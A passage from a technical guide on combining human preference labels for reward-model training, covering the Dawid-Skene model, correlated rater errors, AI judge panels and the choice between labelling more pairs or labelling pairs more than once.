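In step 2, a pair with an 80% chance of being an A counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) assigned each pair entirely to its most probable label after every round. Their version converged up to 7.84 times faster with similar accuracy.

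### How agreement can reveal accuracy

The model needs no reference labels because accurate raters agree with others more often than careless ones do. For raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of pair, the arithmetic is simple. Let e = 2p − 1, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters err independently, then

2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = e₁ × e₂

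Three raters give three agreement rates, which is enough to find three accuracies. Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the other two on 58% of pairs, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52%. The products e₁e₂, e₁e₃ and e₂e₃ are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. So e₁ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two have e = 0.2 and are right 60% of the time.

Suppose these three raters vote A, B and B on a pair, and that before the vote each answer was equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority chose B.

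Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, take logarithms to turn the same calculation into a weighted vote. A rater with the same accuracy p on both kinds of pair gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for the 90% rater and 0.41 for each 60% rater, so it takes six 60% raters to outvote one 90% rater.

Majority vote among these three people is right on 79.2% of pairs, which is worse than the best rater alone. The weighted vote is right on 90%, because it always follows that rater. The two weaker raters affect only the probability that the label is right, which is 95% when both agree with the best rater and 80% when both disagree.

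The algorithm takes many rounds to reach this result. In a very large data set from these raters, the first round compares each rater with the majority and estimates their accuracies at 82%, 76% and 76%. With those estimates, label A has only a 31% chance of being right when the votes are A, B, B. The chance passes 50% in the sixth round and approaches 80% after many more.

### What the model needs from the data

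The raters' assignments have to overlap, because a pair with one label contains no information about who is accurate. Two raters aren't enough either, because many combinations of accuracy produce the same agreement rate. If they agree on 74% of pairs, one may be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or one 99% and the other about 74.5%. Each rater should share a good number of pairs with several others, though they don't all have to label the same ones. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave most comparisons to one person but drew about 10–20% of each person's questions from a shared pool. A team could fit the model to such a pool and learn about its raters without paying for several labels on every pair.

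The model also needs enough labels from each rater. Even if the team knew every true label, it could estimate the accuracy of a rater who is right 75% of the time only to within about 19 percentage points from 20 pairs, and to within about 4 from 400 pairs. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to MultiPref, one of the two preference collections described earlier. A few of its 227 raters had extremely low reliability scores, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs.

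Too few labels can also make a rater look perfect. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard algorithm often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater makes no apparent mistake in five labels, an estimated error rate of 0 gives that rater's vote infinite weight, so it overrides all the others. Pullin and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version with a mild starting assumption about rater accuracy. Its default works roughly like adding eight imaginary labels, 60% of them right, so five correct labels out of five give an estimated accuracy of about 75%. Other versions use data from all the raters to inform each rater's estimate, or estimate fewer numbers for each rater.

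Raters must be better than chance on average, because every solution has a mirror image in which all the true labels are swapped and every accuracy p becomes 1 − p. The votes are equally probable under both solutions. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible one, but if most raters are usually wrong, it leads to the mirror image, in which they appear to be usually right. A single bad rater doesn't cause this problem, because if a rater's estimated accuracy is only 20%, the model counts their votes as evidence for the opposite label.

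### What happens when errors are not independent

The last assumption is that raters' mistakes are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. Sinha and colleagues defend it by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know each other, work in different places and cannot see earlier answers. These conditions rule out copying, but raters can still make the same mistake for the same reason, as in the painkiller example.

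Shared errors first distort the estimates of each rater's accuracy. In the earlier example, the three raters had accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. If raters 2 and 3 make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty AI assistant, they still agree with rater 1 on 58% of pairs but agree with each other on 100%. The formula then gives e₁ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, which is an accuracy of 58% for rater 1, and it gives raters 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100%. The best rater appears to be the worst, so the model follows the other two on every pair and its labels are right 60% of the time. Majority vote is also right 60% of the time, because raters 2 and 3 always form the majority, but it doesn't produce a false estimate of their accuracy.

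When all raters share the same weakness, the Dawid-Skene model greatly overestimates the probability that its labels are correct. The previous section described a data set in which 10% of pairs contain a hidden flaw, and raters mislabel 90% of those pairs and 5% of the rest. Suppose three raters judge every pair, and the flawed answer is equally likely to come first or second.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
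|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| Wrong labels among unanimous pairs | 0.02% | 8.6% |

The model fits these votes perfectly, reproducing the frequency of every possible voting pattern. No one can detect the error from the votes alone, because a pair that 90% of raters get wrong produces the same votes as a pair that 90% get right. Adding raters doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

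An audit that uses reference labels to correct each rater's estimated accuracy to 86.5% helps only partly if the model still assumes independent errors. The model's estimated error rate for unanimous labels is then 0.4%, still about a twentieth of the true figure. The team should therefore rely on a separate audit of unanimous pairs, as in the previous section, instead of the model's confidence.

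### Item difficulty and pairwise scores

The basic Dawid-Skene model assumes that each rater has the same error rates on easy and hard pairs, so it can underestimate the reliability of a rater who receives the hardest ones. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating true labels and reliability together prevents this, but the protection is partial at best because the model still makes that assumption.

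GLAD, a later model, estimates the true label, the rater's skill and the difficulty of the item together, as Sinha and colleagues summarise it. It gives the probability that a rater is right as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × easiness))

where easiness is always positive. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 90% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.1 and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. As items get harder, the probability falls towards 50%, but for a skilled rater it never goes below that. GLAD can therefore represent a confusing pair on which good raters guess. It cannot represent a misleading pair, such as one with an invented citation, on which most good raters choose wrongly.

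Other extensions build on the Bradley-Terry model, which links preferences to differences in score. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version with a reliability parameter θ for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r(A) − r(B))))

At θ = 1 the rater follows the ideal model, and at θ = 0 picks at random. For a score gap of 2.2, a rater with θ = 1 picks the better answer 90% of the time and one with θ = 0.5 picks it 75%. Crowd-BT, an earlier model for ranking items from comparisons, instead gives each rater a probability of reporting the true preference rather than its reverse, so it can also represent raters who systematically vote the wrong way. Such models are most useful when the same answer appears in several comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake, even if nobody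 else judged those pairs.

### How many labels a target error rate needs

Karger, Oh and Shah studied how many labels each item needs when a crowd's raters vary in quality and err independently. They summarised the crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its raters. To bring the error rate down to a target ε, the number of labels per item has to grow in proportion to

(1/q) × ln(1/ε)

Because of the logarithm, reaching 1% errors takes only about twice as many labels in total as reaching 10%. Poor raters require many more labels, because q falls quickly as accuracy approaches 50%. It is 0.64 for 90% raters, 0.25 for 75% raters and 0.04 for 60% raters, so the rule implies that 60% raters need about six times as many labels as 75% raters. The majority-vote formula gives a similar answer. Nine 75% raters bring the error rate below 5%, while it takes about 65 raters at 60%.

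Average accuracy can hide useful raters. If 20% of a crowd is always right and the rest guess, the average accuracy is 60%, but q is 0.2, compared with 0.04 if everyone were right 60% of the time. A method that estimates each rater's reliability can use this difference, while majority vote performs much as it would if everyone were 60% accurate. When raters share errors, neither the rule nor the majority-vote formula holds, and some errors remain however many labels the team buys.

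### Evidence from preference data

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time.

The majority-vote formula predicts 81% agreement if the researchers were always right. But on another subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent too, each researcher was right about 84% of the time. A single rater would then have been right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%, and this majority would have agreed with a researcher on 78% of comparisons, close to the observed 77%. Differences in difficulty could also explain the shortfall from 81%, and comparing raters with researchers cannot reveal mistakes that both groups made.

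Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless usually bought one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. They also found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. The earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned that averaging more labels does not resolve the practical difficulties of an ambiguous task. Its raters had to choose among four summaries that each had different faults, and the paper recommended asking clearer questions where possible.

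Weighting raters helps most when their quality varies widely. In the simulations of *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three, five or seven raters labelled each item. The Dawid-Skene model beat majority vote by 6 to 7 percentage points when some raters were adversarial, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. These conditions favoured Dawid-Skene because the simulated raters were independent, as the model assumes. But *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat both Dawid-Skene and GLAD when each item had 10 to 20 fairly good raters.

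*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) reported only small gains when AI judges predicted people's choices in 34,297 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

| Judges | Best single judge | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small models | 64.68% | 63.93% | 64.71% |
| Five large models | 70.81% | 70.61% | 70.64% |

Neither majority vote nor Dawid-Skene improved meaningfully on the best single judge. Some small models were also consistently biased towards the first answer. When Sun and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, majority vote among the small models rose to 66.32% and Dawid-Skene to 66.46%. Removing the bias this way helped more than modelling it, but doubled the number of judgements.

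Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test on human preference labels in 2026. They fitted a Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels (A, B or a tie) to MultiPref, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the results using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The scores are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, the first corrected for answer length.

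| Labels used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels, extra weight where reliable raters agree | 38.30% | 46.6% |

On Arena-Hard, removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about helped almost as much as using the Dawid-Skene labels. Part of the Dawid-Skene model's benefit may also come from removing pairs, since it classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, and the researchers dropped ties from training. With the full method, the Arena-Hard score of a Qwen model trained on MultiPref fell slightly under two of the three training methods. Huang and colleagues did not compare the labels with reference labels, so the higher win rates do not establish that the labels were more accurate.

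They also tested HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters. They used each label's position in the list in place of a rater's identity, although one position may contain labels from many people. A team that wants to use the model should therefore store a stable, anonymous rater identifier with every label.

Asking raters how much better one answer is than the other may also help. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes and used some of the answers to predict the distribution of the others. With yes-or-no answers, a trained prediction method needed about as many people as simple averaging. With a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer, and with an eleven-point scale 54% fewer. The study predicted the spread of opinion in a population, so the saving may not carry over to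 pairs with one correct label.

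## When raters make the same mistake

When most raters share a mistake, extra raters do not remove it, and a majority vote can make it more common. The gain from extra raters depends on the correlation between raters' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they are always wrong on the same pairs.

### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The formula comes from averaging numerical scores. Suppose k raters each score an answer, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The sum of the errors then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

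(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For n independent raters, the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, five raters count as 2.3 independent raters and ten count as 2.7. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so no panel with that correlation can count as more than 3.3 independent raters.

| Correlation | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Upper limit |
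|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established this result for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the formula for experts who are all equally correlated. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, a note on the geometry behind the result, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

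By the formula, a fifth rater raises the effective number of raters from 2.11 to 2.27 when r = 0.3. If each label costs $2.08, as in the earlier budget, the team pays for that gain at a rate of about $12 per independent rater, six times the price of the first label.

For labels that are simply right or wrong, a team can calculate r from an audit. If each rater is wrong on a share e of the pairs, and two raters are both wrong on a share b, then

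r = (b − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

An earlier example compared two data sets in which raters agreed on 90% of pairs. In one, errors were spread evenly, so r is 0 and five raters count as five. In the other, errors were concentrated on hidden flaws. There, e is 13.5% and b is 8.325%, which makes r 0.56. Five raters then count as 1.5, and adding more can't raise that above 1.8.

### What a vote does to misleading pairs

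An average of correlated scores is no worse than a single score. But a majority vote can be worse than a single vote, because it strengthens whichever answer most raters favour, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose that on 90% of pairs a rater is right with probability 0.75. On the other 10%, a polished answer hides a flaw and the probability is only 0.35. Within each group, raters err independently. The majority-vote formula from the previous section then gives these results:

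| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs right | Flawed pairs right | All pairs right | Share of wrong labels that are on flawed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 35.0% | 71.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 28.2% | 78.8% | 34% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 23.5% | 83.0% | 45% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 17.2% | 87.3% | 65% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 6.0% | 90.3% | 97% |

Moving from one rater to five raises overall accuracy from 71% to 83% but lowers accuracy on the flawed pairs from 35% to 23.5%. A team that tracks only overall accuracy would see only an improvement. With 25 raters, almost every remaining error is a choice of a polished answer with a hidden flaw, and a reward model learns consistent errors of this kind.

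The effective number of raters does little to reveal shared mistakes. Across all pairs, the correlation between two raters' errors is only 0.07, so five raters count as 3.9 independent ones. The correlation is low because few pairs are misleading and raters make many random errors on the rest. A team therefore needs to measure accuracy on flawed pairs separately, for example by planting flaws.

Merging the votes also changes what the reward model learns. A single rater prefers the flawed answer 65% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62 in that answer's favour under the Bradley-Terry model. A majority of five prefers it 76.5% of the time, which raises the gap to 1.18. Training on the five votes as separate labels keeps the gap at 0.62, which reflects the raters' disagreement but still gives the flawed answer the higher score.

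As in the earlier examples, raters can all agree on a wrong label. Here, 5.5% of the labels on which all five raters agree are wrong, and more than 90% of these wrong labels are on flawed pairs.

There is also no general rule for converting the size of a majority into a probability that it is right. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared majority size with accuracy in data from nine subject areas and found that the relationship took many different forms. A team has to measure the relationship for its own raters and kind of pair.

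### Shared mistakes in human crowds

When people make the same mistake in estimating a number, their average is far from the truth. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an experiment in which a large audience answered general-knowledge questions. The average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, close to the 324 metres Stafford gives as correct. For the number of Roman emperors, the average guess was 19.5 and the right answer was 134. Stafford attributes this error to people counting only the famous emperors they could remember. More guesses of the same kind would not have corrected the average.

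Many people can make the same mistake when choosing between two options, even with money at stake. In American football betting, a point spread handicaps the favourite, so with a seven-point spread, a bet on the favourite wins only if that team wins by more than seven points. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games over a whole season, using spreads that the researchers had increased to disadvantage the favourites, so the underdog was usually the better bet. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago summary of the study, bettors predicted favourites 89% of the time. When the researchers warned them that the spreads had been increased, the figure fell only to 83%.

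Experience did not help either, since the bias grew over the season. Simmons explained on the blog Data Colada that bettors form a first impression by answering an easier question, which team will win, and that people rarely talk themselves out of it. A rater who reads two answers for a few minutes may similarly judge which one sounds better informed.

Changing the question worked better than the warning. When Simmons and colleagues asked people to estimate the difference in points instead of betting against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased. A labelling team could try the same approach by asking raters how many of each answer's sources they could find before asking which answer is better. The betting study supports this idea only by analogy, but it suggests that warning raters about fluent answers in the instructions may achieve little.

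Experts share errors too. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) took panels of specialists who had answered technical questions with known answers, and calculated how strongly the experts' middle estimates were correlated in falling above or below the true value. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on dispersion, in a study for European and American nuclear authorities, and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents. By the formula above, the eight experts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts and the five managers to 2.2. However, the formula strictly applies to errors in scores, and these correlations are based only on the direction of the errors.

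In only about half of the panels, Kallen and Cooke could reject the hypothesis that the experts were independent. They thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. The rejections were concentrated in panels that had answered many questions, so the test may have missed dependence in panels that had answered few.

Broomell and Budescu attribute correlation between experts mainly to the information they use. Experts often see the same data and have similar training in how to interpret it. In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlation among the available pieces of information has the strongest influence on how correlated the experts are. Two raters who see only the same two answers are an extreme case, since they have the same evidence.

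### Panels of AI judges

Some teams use AI models as raters because they are cheap and it is easy to run several on the same pair. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much such a panel adds, using nine judges from seven developers. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three collections of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the better answer is known.

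| Collection | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to two to two and a half independent judges. On three of the four collections, the best judge beat the whole panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though a team would need reference labels to know which judge that was. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly better than majority vote on AlphaNLI, about the same on two collections and worse on MNLI. As the previous section explained, its accuracy estimates can be too high for judges who share errors.

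Shared difficulty explains only a small part of this. The prediction for independent judges already allows for three levels of difficulty, based on how much the 100 people disagreed, and this accounted for 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. Using ten levels accounted for 13.5%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, 9.1% of their labels were wrong, compared with a predicted rate of about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

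Kohli also estimated the effective number for people and found 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten. The comparison cannot establish that human raters share far fewer errors, because Kohli drew the ten labels from the same 100 that defined the correct answer. If 90 of the 100 people had made the same mistake, Kohli would have counted those 90 as right and the other ten as wrong. By the same standard, the five raters who preferred the invented clinical trial in the painkiller example would all have been counted as right.

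A majority vote can still be useful when the effective number of judges is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported stated attributes, such as a colour or a weight. The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but none of them did better than the majority vote. An expert audited 100 unanimous labels and overturned none, which puts the error rate for such labels below about 3%. The vote may have worked well partly because the text in front of the judges contained the evidence for each label. The comparison also favoured the vote, because the researchers accepted a label without review if the vote matched the one their software had originally assigned, and 89% of the final labels were accepted this way.

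### Choosing a small panel by past accuracy

If most raters share a mistake, a few may still know better. One way to use their knowledge is to test everyone and keep only the most accurate. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, studied this strategy using about 31,700 numerical estimates by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The researchers ranked the judges by past accuracy, averaged the estimates of the top few, and compared the result with both the top judge's estimate and the average of everyone's estimates.

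Panels of three to six judges beat the top-ranked judge almost every time and did as well as the full group or better. Relying on a single judge is risky because past accuracy is an imperfect guide. In a panel of roughly 50 economists, the most accurate forecaster in the second half of 2005 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation in the next half-year. With a small panel, the team only has to find some of the better judges. In the version published in 2014, the researchers added simulations, analysed 90 data sets and settled on panels of five.

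Research on forecasting gives further support. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), small groups of elite forecasters outperformed larger groups of less accurate ones. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* studied fantasy soccer, in which participants pick real players and score points for their performances. It found that participants' past results could identify better groups in advance and that these groups beat the larger crowd. Soll told Fuqua School of Business that the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from. Many labelling projects have that many.

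All these studies concern estimates or forecasts that later prove right or wrong. Preference labels come with no such feedback, so the team has to provide it. Suppose a fifth of a large pool of raters habitually look up sources and are right on 80% of flawed pairs, while the others are right on about 24%. The average is 35%, as in the central example. A majority vote of five raters picked at random is right on 23.5% of flawed pairs, while a vote of five who habitually look up sources is right on 94%.

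To find the habitual checkers, the team could give each of 40 raters 20 pairs with planted flaws, at a total cost of about $1,667. A habitual checker would get about 16 right, and another rater about five. Ranking raters by how often they agree with the others would tend to place checkers low, because they are usually in the minority on flawed pairs. A team that dismisses the raters who disagree most often may therefore lose its checkers.

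### Varied recruitment and independent work

A team can also try to lower the correlation by recruiting raters with different backgrounds. Suppose the errors of two raters have a correlation of 0.5 if they share a background and 0.1 if they don't. Six raters with the same background then count as 1.7 independent raters. Three raters from each of two backgrounds have an average correlation of 0.26 and count as 2.6, which is more than any number of raters with the same background could reach.

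Variety can even justify accepting somewhat less accurate raters. For numerical judgements, Broomell and Budescu give a formula by Hogarth for how well a panel's average tracks the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = √k × v / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

Let v be the average correlation of one judge's estimates with the truth, and c the average correlation between two judges' estimates. If five judges have v = 0.6 and c = 0.6, the average of their estimates has a correlation of 0.73 with the truth. Five weaker but more varied judges, with v = 0.5 and c = 0.3, reach 0.75.

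Raters from different sources can still make the same errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell slightly, to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. Scarinci and colleagues had somewhat more success with using different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

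Giving human raters different tasks may therefore matter more than recruiting different kinds of people. If one rater looks up every source, a second runs the code and a third checks that the answer makes sense, each has evidence that the others lack. Five raters from five countries who all skim the same two answers may still all believe that the same invented trial is real.

Independent work is a more modest remedy. If raters can see each other's labels, an early mistake can spread by imitation, so the labelling software should hide other people's answers until a rater has submitted one. As the previous section noted, this prevents only copied errors. (A later section deals with raters who work alone but consult the same chatbot.)

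Discussion can even help if it comes after individual answers. In the experiment with the Roman emperors, participants first answered alone and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. According to the abstract, reproduced by Conversational Leadership, averaging just four groups' answers gave better results than averaging thousands of individual ones. Perhaps a member who knew the right answer could explain it to the others, which a vote does not allow. The finding is limited because many groups returned incomplete data, and Stafford notes that the final analysis covered only 1,400 of the 5,180 people. It still supports having raters record a choice alone and then discuss the pairs they disagree on, though this would miss any pair they all got wrong.

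### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to recover the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect most others to say yes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, so the method selects no. Weighting votes by confidence fails on this question because both groups are about equally sure.

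The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions, and 48% fewer on state capitals. The study also asked art professionals to judge the prices of artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance. This is the same effect as on the misleading pairs above, and the method corrected for it by requiring only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as high-priced.

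The result most relevant to paid raters is weaker. Errors fell by only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On most questions, these workers predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

Five raters per pair are also too few to apply the method directly. Suppose that on a misleading pair 65% of raters would choose the flawed answer B. Those who choose B predict that 85% of raters will choose it, and those who choose A predict 75%. In a large crowd the average prediction is 81.5%, well above B's actual share of 65%, so the method correctly selects A. With five raters it selects A unless all five choose B, so it is right on 88% of such pairs. But suppose raters make the same predictions on a sound pair, where B is better and 90% of raters would choose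 it. Even one vote for A lowers B's share to 80%, below the average prediction of 83%, and the method wrongly selects A. It is wrong on 41% of such pairs, compared with 1% for majority vote.

A team with small panels could instead send a pair for review when a surprising number of raters dissent. The extra question takes only seconds and needs no reference labels. However, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, the method is limited by the information people have. If no rater has looked for the invented trial, nobody knows that the majority is wrong.

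### Treating one report as enough

One rater can often prove that a hidden flaw exists. If a rater searches for a clinical trial and finds that it doesn't exist, four colleagues who didn't search have no evidence against that finding. Under an any-flag rule, the team asks raters to report specific flaws and treats an answer as flawed if at least one rater reports one.

Suppose five raters each have a 20% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The chance that at least one finds it is

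1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

A majority vote, which requires three of the five to report it, would catch only 6%.

The gain from adding raters is smaller if there are some flaws that none of them can find. Suppose half of the flaws can never be found and each rater has a 40% chance of finding any of the others. Each rater still finds 20% overall, but five raters together find 92% of the findable half (1 − 0.6⁵), which is 46% of all flaws. Ten raters would find just under 50%, and no number of raters with the same time and knowledge would find more than half. A team that knew only the 20% figure could not tell whether its raters could find every flaw or only half of them. Planting known flaws can help, because a planted flaw that no rater ever reports is evidence that some flaws can't be found by any of them.

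The rule also produces more false alarms as raters are added. If each rater wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound answers, and the false alarms are independent, 23% of sound answers receive at least one from a team of five (1 − 0.95⁵). Correlation helps here. If all the false alarms fall on a tenth of the sound answers, where each rater objects half of the time, only about 10% of sound answers receive one.

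Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a flaw, the raters can't detect half of the flaws, and false alarms are independent. The five raters then correctly flag 46 answers and wrongly flag about 204, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. A team that reversed its labels based on these flags would do more harm than good. It should instead verify each flag before changing a label, and require each rater to name the false claim or the failing line of code. Another person may need five minutes to check one named claim. At $25 an hour, verifying all 250 flags would then cost about $520, compared with about $15,600 for a half-hour expert audit of each flagged answer.

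## Several labels per pair or more pairs

Once a rater has labelled a pair, the next $2.08 can buy a second opinion on that pair or a first label for a new one. The better choice depends on what the labels are for. A reward model learns from patterns across many pairs, so it usually gains more from new ones. A team that wants to know how opinions of an answer are split needs many labels for that answer. Audits also need more than one label per pair, but only to find out how often the ordinary labels are wrong.

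### How training averages out random errors

Voting corrects labels one pair at a time, but a model can often learn the right preference without anyone identifying the wrong labels. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer with an arithmetic mistake, and raters independently pick the correct answer 75% of the time. About 750 labels then favour the correct answer and 250 favour the mistake. The wrong labels share no other pattern that the model could learn, so the best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula scores correct answers 1.1 higher than incorrect ones.

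A simple measure compares labelling plans. Count each label for the better answer as +1 and each label for the worse answer as −1. If raters are right with probability p, a label is worth 2p − 1 on average, so N labels add up to about N(2p − 1). The random scatter in that sum grows only with √N. Dividing the sum by the scatter and squaring the result gives

strength of evidence = N × (2p − 1)²

This is roughly the number of perfect labels that would teach the model as much.

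With a budget of 15,000 labels from raters who are right 75% of the time, labelling 15,000 pairs once gives a score of 15,000 × 0.5² = 3,750. Labelling 5,000 pairs three times and taking the majority vote raises the accuracy to 84.4% but lowers the score to 5,000 × 0.6875² = 2,363.

| Accuracy of each rater | 15,000 pairs, one label | 5,000 pairs, vote of three | 3,000 pairs, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
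| 60% | 600 | 438 | 400 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 2,363 | 1,886 |
| 90% | 9,600 | 4,456 | 2,898 |

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that voting does worse in this comparison for any odd number of raters and any accuracy above 50%. With three raters of accuracy p, a majority vote multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. So (2p − 1)² grows by a factor of at most 2.25, while the number of pairs falls by a factor of three.

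A team can save labels by buying a third only when the first two raters disagree, since a third cannot change the result when they agree. With raters who are right 75% of the time, this takes 2.375 labels per pair on average, covers 6,316 pairs and scores 2,985. The team can also train on all three labels separately instead of taking a vote. Labels for the same pair partly repeat each other, with a correlation of 0.25 in this example. By the formula for the effective number of raters, three such labels count as two, so the 5,000 pairs score 2,500. Both plans beat a plain vote of three, but score below the 3,750 from one label per pair.

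The measure assumes that raters err independently and are equally accurate on every pair. It also assumes that new pairs cost nothing and are as informative as the old ones, that the model averages over wrong labels instead of memorising them, and that no single feature of an answer largely determines which answer is better.

Squaring also gives raters who are right 35% of the time the same score as raters who are right 65% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether their labels teach the right lesson or the wrong one. Suppose again that a tenth of pairs contain a hidden flaw and that raters are right on only 35% of those pairs.

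| | 15,000 pairs, one label | 5,000 pairs, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a hidden flaw | 1,500 | 500 |
| Wrong labels on those pairs | 975 (65%) | 359 (72%) |
| Learned score gap in favour of the flawed answer | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Neither collecting several labels per pair nor labeling more pairs removes the error that raters share. Raters have the same few minutes and the same knowledge under both plans, so the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher.

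### Why experiments on training disagree

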